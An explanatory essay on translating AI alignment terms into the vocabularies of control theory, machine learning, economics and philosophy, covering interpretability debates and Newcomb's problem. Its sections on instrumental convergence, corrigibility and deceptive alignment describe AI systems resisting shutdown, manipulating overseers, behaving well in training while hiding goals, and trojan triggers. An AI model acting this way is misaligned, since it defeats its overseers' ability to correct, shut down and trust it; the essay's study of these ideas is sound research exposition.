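# Translating AI alignment terms into the vocabularies of economics, control theory, philosophy and machine learning

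## What the terms mean and what counts as an equivalent

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its researchers have coined many terms, often outside academic journals, for problems that often seem partly familiar to readers from older disciplines. Economists know about employees who neglect what their employers want, for example, and control engineers know about machines that drift off course and need correction. Several writers have therefore tried to translate the alignment terms into the vocabularies of economics, control theory, philosophy and machine learning. A *coinage* is a term that alignment researchers invented or gave a special meaning, and a *host field* is the established discipline into whose vocabulary someone translates it.

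### Five coinages

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share means, such as gaining resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it before it had that name. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) described "drives" that any sufficiently advanced AI system would have unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced the whole argument to its simplest case. A machine with the goal of playing good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) listed five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system built only to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to seek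 all of them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people don't have for filing tax returns even though filing them helps with almost any plan in life.

*Corrigibility* is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers. Robert Miles suggested the word in May 2014, when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked online for a name for the idea, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, released the founding paper that October. In the workshop version, *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require at least four things of a corrigible agent. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the damage, and preserves their power to correct any further systems it builds. Their worked example is an agent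 with a shutdown button and a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. If shutting down after a press scores too low, the agent has reason to keep the programmers from pressing the button, and if it scores too high, the agent has reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something harmful. The researchers could balance the two scores in a simple case but knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

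The remaining terms concern machine learning and were coined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In machine learning, designers choose an objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model scores well on it. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since a meta-optimizer sits one level above the learning algorithm and a mesa-optimizer one level below. Hubinger and colleagues meant the name to replace "optimization daemon", which they thought misleadingly human. Whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on the procedure inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for a way to do so; its designer did. A neural network that predicts the results of several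 plans and picks the best one does search, and it is a mesa-optimizer if the learning algorithm found that procedure by itself.

*Inner alignment* is the match between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective of its training. Hubinger and colleagues defined it for mesa-optimizers only, though some later writers apply it to any system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its goal does not. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It gets one point for reaching a door during training, but it would have earned the same points by pursuing the goal "reach something red", so no one could have told from its training scores which goal it had learned. If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and it expertly goes to the red objects, it has failed at inner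 alignment.

*Outer alignment* is the match between the training objective and what the designers want. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find ways to take them even if that loses the game. Such a program could have perfect inner alignment, pursuing exactly the objective its designers wrote down, and still be outer misaligned because that objective was wrong. Soares and colleagues describe a real case from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit that worked as a radio, picking up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

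### Glossaries, crosswalks and four verdicts

A glossary defines a field's terms for its readers. Hubinger and colleagues end their paper with one, and other glossaries cover alignment as a whole. A crosswalk pairs one field's terms with another's. Pairing two terms is a stronger claim than defining one, because it implies that someone who knows the first should already know something about the second and may be able to use it.

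*Robots, Games, Life, Markets*, an online crosswalk table, matches total reward in reinforcement learning with payoff in game theory, fitness in evolution and profit in markets. Some entries carry a question mark, such as "matching theory?" for the market counterpart of reward design, and one cell contains only a question mark. The table is explicitly a map "from theory to theory, not phenomenon to phenomenon". Fitness and profit can play the same role in two sets of equations even if genes are not much like firms. This distinction matters for alignment, where people easily move from "this problem has the same form as hiring a manager" to "an AI system is like a manager".

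An alignment term can relate to another field's vocabulary in four ways. A term from the other field is an *exact equivalent* if it can replace the alignment term in any claim without changing whether the claim is true. It is a *partial equivalent* if its meaning is broader or narrower than the alignment term's, or only overlaps with it. A *false friend* is a word that both fields use with different meanings. If the other field has *no counterpart*, a translator has to explain the alignment term or borrow it.

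Grades of this kind already exist for library catalogues. W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a web standard for linking the subject vocabularies of different collections, separates exact matches from close, broader, narrower and related ones. An exact match requires high confidence that two concepts are interchangeable across a wide range of searches, while a close match requires them to be interchangeable only in some. If A is an exact match for B and B for C, then A is also an exact match for C, but the standard does not apply this rule to close matches. A translator who goes from alignment to economics by way of machine learning, with a partial equivalent at each step, can therefore end up with a term that has little to do with the original.

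Two tests help to choose among the verdicts. In the substitution test, we replace the alignment term in a true claim with the proposed equivalent from the other field and check whether the claim is still true. Suppose someone proposes "subagent" for "mesa-optimizer". A mesa-optimizer is a neural network that runs some optimization process. That claim becomes false if "subagent" replaces "mesa-optimizer", because a subagent would be a part inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this reading.

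The methods test checks whether the host field's theorems and methods apply once a term has been translated. A correct translation can fail this test because theorems have conditions. For example, control engineers call the thing they control the *plant*, which is a correct translation of what reinforcement learning researchers call the environment. Control theory has a complete solution for plants with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Researchers can use that solution if their environment meets these conditions, but not if it is a game of chess.

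### A translation that works

Reinforcement learning and optimal control are an example of successful translation between vocabularies. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to choose actions that bring high total reward, while in optimal control, an engineer looks for a way to steer a system at the lowest total cost. Sutton, Barto and Williams stated the connection in the title of their 1992 paper, *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. In a footnote in their textbook, Sutton and Barto explain that they chose "agent", "environment" and "action" over the engineers' "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because more readers will understand them.

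Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a list of 18 pairs to spare readers from either side confusion. Among them are these:

| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control | What both mean |
|---|---|---|
| agent | controller | whatever makes the choices |
| environment | system | whatever responds to them |
| action | control | a single choice |
| reward | cost, with the sign reversed | the score for one step |
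| value function | cost function, with the sign reversed | the expected total score from a given state onward |
| prediction | policy evaluation | working out how well a fixed way of choosing does |
| state abstraction | aggregation | treating many states as one |
| episode | finite trajectory | a run that ends |
| continuing task | infinite trajectory | a run that does not end |

The list has no entry for "policy", the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (2022) equates a policy with a control law and the environment with the plant.

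Sutton and Barto describe a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that makes a useful chemical. In the language of reinforcement learning one might write:

> The agent looks for a policy that maximizes expected total reward in its environment, the bioreactor, where the reward is the rate of production.

An optimal control engineer would write:

> The controller searches for a control law that minimizes expected total cost in its plant, the bioreactor. The cost is the negative of the production rate.

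Translating the engineer's sentence back with the same pairs gives the original. Replacing "reward" with "cost" also requires changing the sign and replacing "maximizes" with "minimizes", so the substitution is not quite word for word. The terms still count as exact equivalents because the rule is fixed in advance and works for every sentence.

The mathematics passes over just as cleanly. Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from state s. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in that state, s′ the state that comes next, E the average over possible next states, and γ a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation, the basis of a method called dynamic programming:

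> V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Now write c = −r for cost and J = −V for the lowest expected total cost. The equation becomes −J(s) = max over a of { −c(s, a) − γ E[J(s′)] }. The largest of a set of negated numbers is minus the smallest of the originals, so

> J(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ E[J(s′)] }

Control theorists usually minimize a cost, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward when the cost is the negative of the reward. The same action solves both problems, and any algorithm that solves one equation solves the other. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017), a set of course notes, calls reward and cost "trivially equivalent" for this reason.

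Engineers often assume that costs are never negative and reach zero at the target, but a reward of +1 becomes a cost of −1. Adding 1 to the cost of every step removes the negative number. In a task that never ends, this raises the total discounted cost from every state by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), so the best control law stays the same. If runs can end at different times, the added cost penalizes longer runs, so the best control law may change.

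The pairing does even better under the methods test. Control theorists prove that a system is stable by using a Lyapunov function, a kind of measure of distance from the target that never increases as the system moves. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that in the linear case with quadratic cost, the function J is a Lyapunov function because it falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. So a researcher who only tried to maximize reward also gets a proof of stability. Vernade and colleagues also combined methods from both fields in one controller for a simulated running robot. A reinforcement learning algorithm chose the movements, and an adaptive controller from control theory kept the joints on track. The robot performed well while adapting to changes in its joint dynamics.

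Some pairs of terms from these two fields are not exact equivalents. Bertsekas equates "learning" with solving a dynamic programming problem without a model, but some reinforcement learning algorithms do learn a model, so his phrase is narrower than the word. The 2017 course notes pair "stochastic policy" with "deterministic policy", which reflects each field's usual usage, but a deterministic policy is a special case of a stochastic one. "Continuous" can mean different things in the two fields. Vernade and colleagues point out that a control engineer's "continuous" setting is what reinforcement learning researchers call "continuing", a run without end, while "continuous" in reinforcement learning usually means that states or actions vary smoothly.

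*Persistent excitation* is harder to translate. In control theory, it is the condition that a system's observed behavior contains enough information to identify its unknown parameters. Producing that information can disturb the system the controller is supposed to keep steady. Vernade and colleagues liken this tension to the one between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to try inferior actions in order to learn. The ideas overlap, but excitation is a property of data and exploration is something an agent does, so the terms are at best partial equivalents.

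An exact translation can also mislead, because readers in different fields may infer different things from it. "Optimal policy" correctly becomes "optimal control law", but "optimal" is close to the highest praise in reinforcement learning, while control engineers have traditionally put stability ahead of optimality. Vernade and colleagues note that the control literature is full of designs that were optimal on paper but too fragile to use.

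### What is in dispute

There is no accepted list like Bertsekas's for terms coined in alignment. People disagree about whether the terms name anything new. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the corrigibility paper, referred to "a new problem area", yet Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a chess program that is a plain failure of outer alignment without using that phrase. People also disagree about whether the terms should be translated at all, because a word from the host field carries its own assumptions, as "optimal" does. It is also uncertain whether translation saves any work. Reinforcement learning and control theory share their central equation, and published work has connected them since at least 1992, but Vernade and colleagues still found a significant gap between the two communities in 2026.

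## The case that alignment terms rename known ideas

Critics have made the charge of renaming most forcefully against interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained models. Many safety researchers work on it, especially on *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reverse engineer a network's computations. In a 2023 post from his series the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who works on interpretability, listed ideas he thought safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed.

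Casper thought the safety community rediscovered known ideas mostly for social reasons. A few organizations do most of the safety-motivated work, their members know one another, and he had often heard people advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading the literature. Researchers can then end up knowing only part of the field and sometimes rediscover the rest. The year before, he had helped write a survey of methods for looking inside neural networks. Of its 21 subsections, four drew significantly on the safety community's work, and only one covered circuits, the approach that community liked best.

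Four of Casper's pairings are specific enough to put through the substitution test and the methods test.

### Superposition and entanglement

A layer of a neural network consists of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron has a number called its activation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a photo contains a dog. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which makes the network harder to interpret. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

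Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show how two neurons can represent three features. Feature A sets the neurons to 1 and 0, feature B to −0.5 and 0.87, and feature C to −0.5 and −0.87. Drawn as arrows in a plane, the three pairs of numbers point 120 degrees apart. When several features are on, each neuron's activation is the sum of their numbers for that neuron. Reading a feature back means multiplying each neuron's activation by that feature's number for the neuron, adding the two products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

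| Features on | Activations | Totals for A, B, C | Readout for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when only one feature is on. When two are on, it gives both at half strength, and when all three are on, it gives zero because the arrows cancel. The scheme works only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually off. If each is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is on half the time.

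Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were often on, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

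Casper thought these researchers should have used the term *entanglement*. An entangled representation mixes the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's shape and color, across the same neurons, while a disentangled one keeps them apart. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used the term in 2012, and Casper knew of no earlier use in deep learning. Enough work followed that the topic had its own survey by 2022.

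The idea is older than either word. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared ways in which neurons might encode colored shapes. With four colors and four shapes, a code with one neuron per combination needs 16 neurons, and a code with one neuron per color and one per shape needs eight. A dense code, which Thorpe called "distributed", gives each combination its own pattern of activity and needs only four.

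The words "polysemous" and "superposition" came from research on language. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that the senses of an ambiguous word lie "in linear superposition" within its single embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in a model. They separated the senses with sparse coding, which rebuilds each embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons in image models that respond to several unrelated things. By 2020 they were calling these neurons polysemantic and using the word "superposition". According to Casper, "entanglement" was a much more standard term at the time, yet the two publications together contained only one remark about it, without a citation.

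In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and listed disentanglement, compressed sensing and population codes in neuroscience among related ideas. They claimed two new contributions, a direct demonstration of superposition in neural networks and a theory of when it happens. Casper acknowledged that their discussion of earlier work was much more thorough, so his charge of overstated novelty fits the publications of 2017 and 2020 better than this one.

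One reader replied to Casper that it isn't necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Casper answered that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. The reader was not persuaded and replied that starting from scratch can help a field. A more convincing complaint would name, for instance, a result that someone presented as new after others had published it. In a separate comment, Casper blamed the safety community's work on polysemanticity and superposition for "generational confusion and insularity".

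"Entanglement" fails the substitution test for "superposition". The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, whereas superposition is a hypothesis that could explain it. Shi and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition, in which "red" sets two neurons to 0.71 and 0.71, and "round" sets them to −0.71 and 0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But there is no superposition, because the two feature directions are at right angles and a rotation can give each feature its own neuron with no loss. "Entanglement" is a reasonable partial equivalent of "polysemanticity", but substituting it for "superposition" makes some true claims false.

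Some researchers now use both vocabularies in one sentence. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes tests of whether a method can "disentangle the features from superposition", where disentangling is the remedy for superposition.

The methods test links superposition to a different host field, compressed sensing. No rotation can give three features a neuron each when there are only two neurons, so superposition requires tools that can find more directions than there are dimensions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a small number of measurements, provides the theory for this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, describes superposition as "arguably just taking these ideas seriously in the context of neural representations".

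The theorems show how the required width of a layer depends on k, the maximum number of features that can be on at once. If the decoder searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, the required width grows roughly in proportion to k. If the decoder can only multiply and add, the width must grow nearly as fast as k². When ten times as many features can be on together, the layer must be about ten times as wide with the first decoder and about a hundred times as wide with the second.

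Trained networks don't meet all the conditions of these theorems. An engineer who uses compressed sensing normally knows the directions in which the signals were stored, but researchers have to estimate those directions for a trained network. They use *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Networks also compute new features from those they have stored. For one family of yes-or-no tasks, the number of results a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number a network of fixed depth can compute grows no faster than about the square of the width. Compressed sensing covers storage and recovery but not this computation,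 so it is only a partial equivalent.

Thorpe's term is a partial equivalent as well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains that the broader term covers both *composition*, in which a red square activates a neuron for red and a neuron for square, and superposition, in which features share neurons. There is a tradeoff between the two, because a layer of m on-off neurons can hold either m features that combine freely or exponentially many that never occur together, but not both. People sometimes credit distributed representations with both advantages at once, and the narrower term "superposition" makes that mistake easier to spot. Olah did not claim to have discovered the distinction and asked readers for earlier references.

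### Circuits and program synthesis

A *circuit* is a group of components in a network that together carry out a task. To explain one, researchers guess what algorithm it follows and test the guess, for instance by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Casper thought that guessing was the hard part and that computer scientists already had names for it. *Program synthesis* is the automatic writing of a program that meets a specification, such as a list of inputs with their correct outputs. Guessing the algorithm from the network's behavior is much the same task, while guessing it from the network's internal structure is something like translating a program from one language into another.

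Casper used this pairing to predict that neural networks would be hard to translate into programs. Program synthesis and program translation are textbook subjects, and experts know that their methods fail on large problems. Neural networks should be harder still, since even the languages that programmers struggle to translate are discrete and readable. The difficulty doesn't show in small demonstrations because a person can write the program by hand. Casper wanted researchers to automate the work of guessing the program, and he pointed to existing tools that extract decision trees from networks or distill networks into short programs.

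One reader thought the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word for it. The reader added that in many cases in science, toy problems led to theories that solved real ones. Another reader pointed out that mechanistic interpretability researchers already compared their work to recovering source code from a compiled program. Casper replied that they had drawn the analogy but had not developed any methods from it.

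Program synthesis is only a partial equivalent of explaining a network's circuit. Synthesis succeeds with any program that works, while an explanation has to describe the method the network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A program that adds the two numbers and takes the remainder always gives the right answer, so it solves the synthesis problem. But the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, so the program is a false explanation of how the network works.

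Methods pass between interpretability and program synthesis, at least on small tasks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a trained network into a finite state machine, a simple device that moves between a fixed set of states, and then into Python code. The system produced correct programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 solved 30, but failed on 13 that the system solved. The system used interpretability as a means of program synthesis, the reverse of what Casper had proposed.

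Larger-scale automation has come mostly from general-purpose AI. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) reports that models such as Claude and Gemini already do interpretability research when asked, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting their work. Casper, by contrast, had expected testing to be the easier half of the job.

### Deceptive alignment and trojans

*Deceptive alignment*, another term coined by Hubinger and colleagues, describes a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that nobody changes them. It pursues those goals once it is safe from correction. A *trojan* is a weakness that an attacker hides in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. An image classifier with a trojan might work normally until a certain sticker appears in an image, then misclassify that image.

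Casper called detecting and fixing trojans almost identical to detecting and fixing deceptive alignment, and explained why on the podcast AXRP in May 2023. Like a model with a trojan, a deceptively aligned model has triggers for bad behavior that ordinary training and testing won't reveal. In both cases, researchers have to work out what a model will do on unusual inputs they have never seen. He didn't think the field had much of a blind spot here, since many safety researchers already knew about the connection and used trojans in their work. Others have made the stronger claim that scheming needs no special terms.

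A reply to Casper objected that deception is a much fuzzier category than trojans. Methods for finding trojans rely on a model acting very differently when a certain cue appears. A deceptive model might show no such change, and whether we call its behavior deceptive depends partly on our standards for how it should reason. The substitution test supports the objection. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so helps it achieve its goals later, whereas a trojan needs no goals or plans. Trojans are also inserted on purpose, while deceptive alignment would normally be an accident.

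The pairing is more useful for methods, though mostly for ruling tools out. Researchers who plant a trojan know what the trigger is, so they can check whether a tool finds it. Casper helped build a benchmark this way, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work by him and others in which methods that generate revealing inputs struggled to identify trojans. A tool that misses a planted trigger is unlikely to find one that nobody planted. Success is weaker evidence, because a deceptive model could respond to any sign that testing is over, which need not be a fixed pattern like a sticker.

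### Contrast-consistent search and contrastive probing

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from a network's activations. If a probe can predict whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations carry information about tense. Ordinary probes learn from examples that people have labeled. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, a method of searching for a network's representation of truth without labels.

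Their method takes a statement and its negation. The probe assigns them probabilities p and q of being true, and training minimizes a penalty:

> (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The total penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5, and 1.45 for two probabilities of 0.9.

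Casper liked the method and called his objections to its presentation nitpicks. He would have named it contrastive probing, since it trains a probe on contrasting pairs. He also thought "unsupervised" was the wrong word, because someone has to prepare pairs of true and false statements. Machine learning researchers would call that self-supervised. The paper used the word "probe", but Casper said it did not engage with the literature on probing, where others had already tried training without labels.

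One reader objected in the replies that researchers who publish on the same concept seldom do exactly the same technical thing. That applies here, because contrastive probing is a broader term than contrast-consistent search. Contrast-consistent search is defined by the requirement that p and q add up to one, but a probe could learn from contrasting pairs in many other ways. Casper's term is still accurate as a name for the family the method belongs to.

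It is also useful, because that family comes with well-known warnings. Language researchers found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they developed better baselines in response. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe may find information the network never uses. Both problems could affect a probe for truth. Sharkey and his co-authors, who include Casper, also repeat Casper's point that contrast-consistent search needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

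### Two communities and the word "mechanistic"

The term "mechanistic interpretability" has caused similar trouble. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found people using it in four ways:

- for research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, steps that turn its inputs into its outputs
- for any research that examines a model's internals
- for any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic
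- for interpretability research in general, especially on language models

Someone who says that a paper "isn't mechanistic" may be commenting on its method or on its authors' friends.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. Most interpretability researchers in computer vision were then making saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from this work, and within computer vision the two did differ. The following year his group turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been examining the neurons, attention patterns and activations of such models since at least 2016, and had held a popular annual workshop on the subject since 2018. To them, the group's goals and methods looked like a continuation of their own. Whether a new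 term renames a known idea can therefore depend on which field a critic compares it with.

The newcomers often came from outside NLP, and many joined because they believed that AI posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. When it began to appear at conferences, they complained online that it ignored years of earlier work, and one joked that the field was reinventing probing again.

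Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for reinvention consists of social media posts like that one, and both had published in the older tradition. But they also give an example that anyone can check, the history of *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a paper from that year, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. This is close to the specific case that the reader asked Casper for, though it is a misplaced credit and not a false claim of discovery.

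Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newcomers did more than repeat earlier work. They say research on *induction heads* went beyond earlier studies of single attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier words. Induction heads work with other heads to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA. The mechanistic community also brought money and attention, and many NLP researchers have since adopted its label.

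### Lost methods and lost references

Casper believed that the separation had deprived safety researchers of useful methods. He thought the disentanglement literature had produced valuable methods for making networks easier to understand by design, while the safety community had not. One of that community's few attempts was the softmax linear unit, introduced in a 2022 paper, which makes neurons in a layer compete to be active. Casper recognized this as lateral inhibition, a long-established idea; AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had used a form of it. He complained that the 2022 paper hardly engaged with such work and made the technique look more original than it was.

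Reading the older papers may not have solved the problem, however. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train networks with interpretable activations have hurt performance and still left some superposition. They don't test the older disentanglement methods, so Casper could be right about those.

He also thought that the failure to recognize program synthesis had led to "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems". The toy models of superposition are a counterexample. The superposition hypothesis, together with the failure of methods that find no more directions than dimensions, motivated the search for better tools that led to sparse autoencoders. By 2025, these and their relatives had become the most popular way to break down a network's activations without labels.

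His worry about generations of researchers who don't know each other's work is easier to support. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides for newcomers often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Measuring how wide the gap is would take counts of citations and co-authors, not anecdotes. Recent reviews do show what their authors now read.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in a journal in September 2025, acknowledges a good deal of older work. It cites Saphra and Wiegreffe on the confusion over "mechanistic" and traces probes to NLP papers from 2015. It cites Geoffrey Hinton (1981) for the idea that representations need not line up with single neurons, along with neuroscientists who found neurons with mixed responses in brains. But it credits the superposition hypothesis to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues,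 without mentioning Arora's group at that point, and it refers to disentangling only in passing. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) also looks to older work, arguing that existing ideas about how vectors can represent combinations of things may hold important clues for mechanistic interpretability.

The survey by Shi and colleagues, from September 2026, bases much of its theory on sparse coding from 1996 and compressed sensing from 2003 onward, and it uses a bound from 1974 on how much directions must overlap. The field has clearly adopted ideas from compressed sensing, but it has adopted less from the older literature on entanglement. The search terms that Shi and colleagues list include "superposition", "polysemanticity", "dictionary learning" and "feature geometry", but neither "entanglement" nor "disentanglement". Their search would therefore have missed a paper that used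 only those two words for the subject, though they could still have found it by following citations.

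## The case that translation loses what the terms were coined for

Casper wanted researchers to recognize the older work behind new names. But pairing a new term with an older one can mislead readers into thinking they already know what the new term means. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2012, after a colleague paired his essays with academic work.

### A list and a reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences, a long series of blog posts on rationality, science, philosophy and AI, cite few academic sources. In *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) gave three reasons for supplying references. Without them, some readers would think the views in the essays more parochial than they were, some would think them more original, and anyone who wanted to read further would have trouble finding the related work. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity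 Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became MIRI.

Muehlhauser sorted his pairings by how likely readers were to have missed the connection. The posts on evolution were an obvious case, since any good textbook covers most of the same material. The essays on the foundations of ethics were less obvious, but he wrote that their theory has much in common with the theories of the philosophers Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, so some published objections to those also apply to it. The last group was work that he thought Yudkowsky had not known about at the time, including a decision theory by the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

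Replying in the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that his posts on evolution and cognitive biases report standard science. But he thought the list vastly overstated the similarities in philosophy, because philosophers have held so many views that one can find a conclusion resembling almost anything. He argued that most of the substance lies in the motivations, the arguments, the exact form of the conclusions and what people do with them. He added that someone who judged later academic work by such a generous standard could just as wrongly claim that Yudkowsky had invented all of it by 2008.

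Yudkowsky also worried about the list's effect on readers. Someone had already tweeted that the Sequences were mostly not original, and he thought this was predictable, because readers ignore qualifying words. He did not expect the list to lead people to look the ideas up, because they would think they had already read them. He would rather have told them about academic work written in the same spirit but with different content.

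Muehlhauser answered that he had never claimed the arguments or the exact conclusions were the same, and he added a note that most of the content was probably original. In his experience, people usually overestimated the essays' originality. One reader in the same discussion had wrongly named two ideas as original to Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser also pointed out that the tweet was a single misreading, while several commenters had found the references useful. Another reader told him that he should have asked Yudkowsky to check the pairings and given examples of original work. Muehlhauser agreed that he could have spent a paragraph on originality.

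One commenter who had never read the essays wrote that the list had made them much less likely to, which is the kind of reaction Yudkowsky feared. We can't tell from a handful of comments which mistake is more common. His claim about substance is easier to check, because we can compare the two ideas in a pair.

### Why a field might want its own word

There are two general arguments for coining new terms. The first is that an established term brings in its field's assumptions. Someone who hears that a new theory is a variant of causal decision theory will expect it to reach the usual conclusions of causal decision theorists, whereas someone who hears an unfamiliar name has to look at the definition. The second is that people who start from a different problem may find things the established field has missed, but if they adopt its vocabulary at the outset, they may also adopt its view of which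 questions are worth asking.

The hardest test for both is Muehlhauser's boldest claim, that Spohn had already discovered Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, as a variant of causal decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

Both theories address a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

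Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence about what is in the box. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

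Causal decision theorists count only what a choice can cause, and it can't change what is already in the box. Let q be the probability that the million is there. The opaque box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. So causal decision theorists take both and usually leave with $1,000. Asked why they aren't rich, they answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, recalls that he had been convinced of this answer since 1976 but eventually found it self-pitying.

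### Two causal graphs

Spohn and Yudkowsky both work with causal graphs, in which nodes stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. In the standard graph for Newcomb's problem, your choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the money you get. No arrow joins the choice and the prediction, so a causal decision theorist treats them as independent.

This leaves the predictor's success unexplained. If neither the choice nor the prediction causes the other, they presumably have a common cause. In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells drew a graph in which some unknown factor causes both the prediction and your decision, and your decision causes your act. But if you know your own state of mind, your act gives you no further information about the unknown factor, so Eells still recommended taking both boxes.

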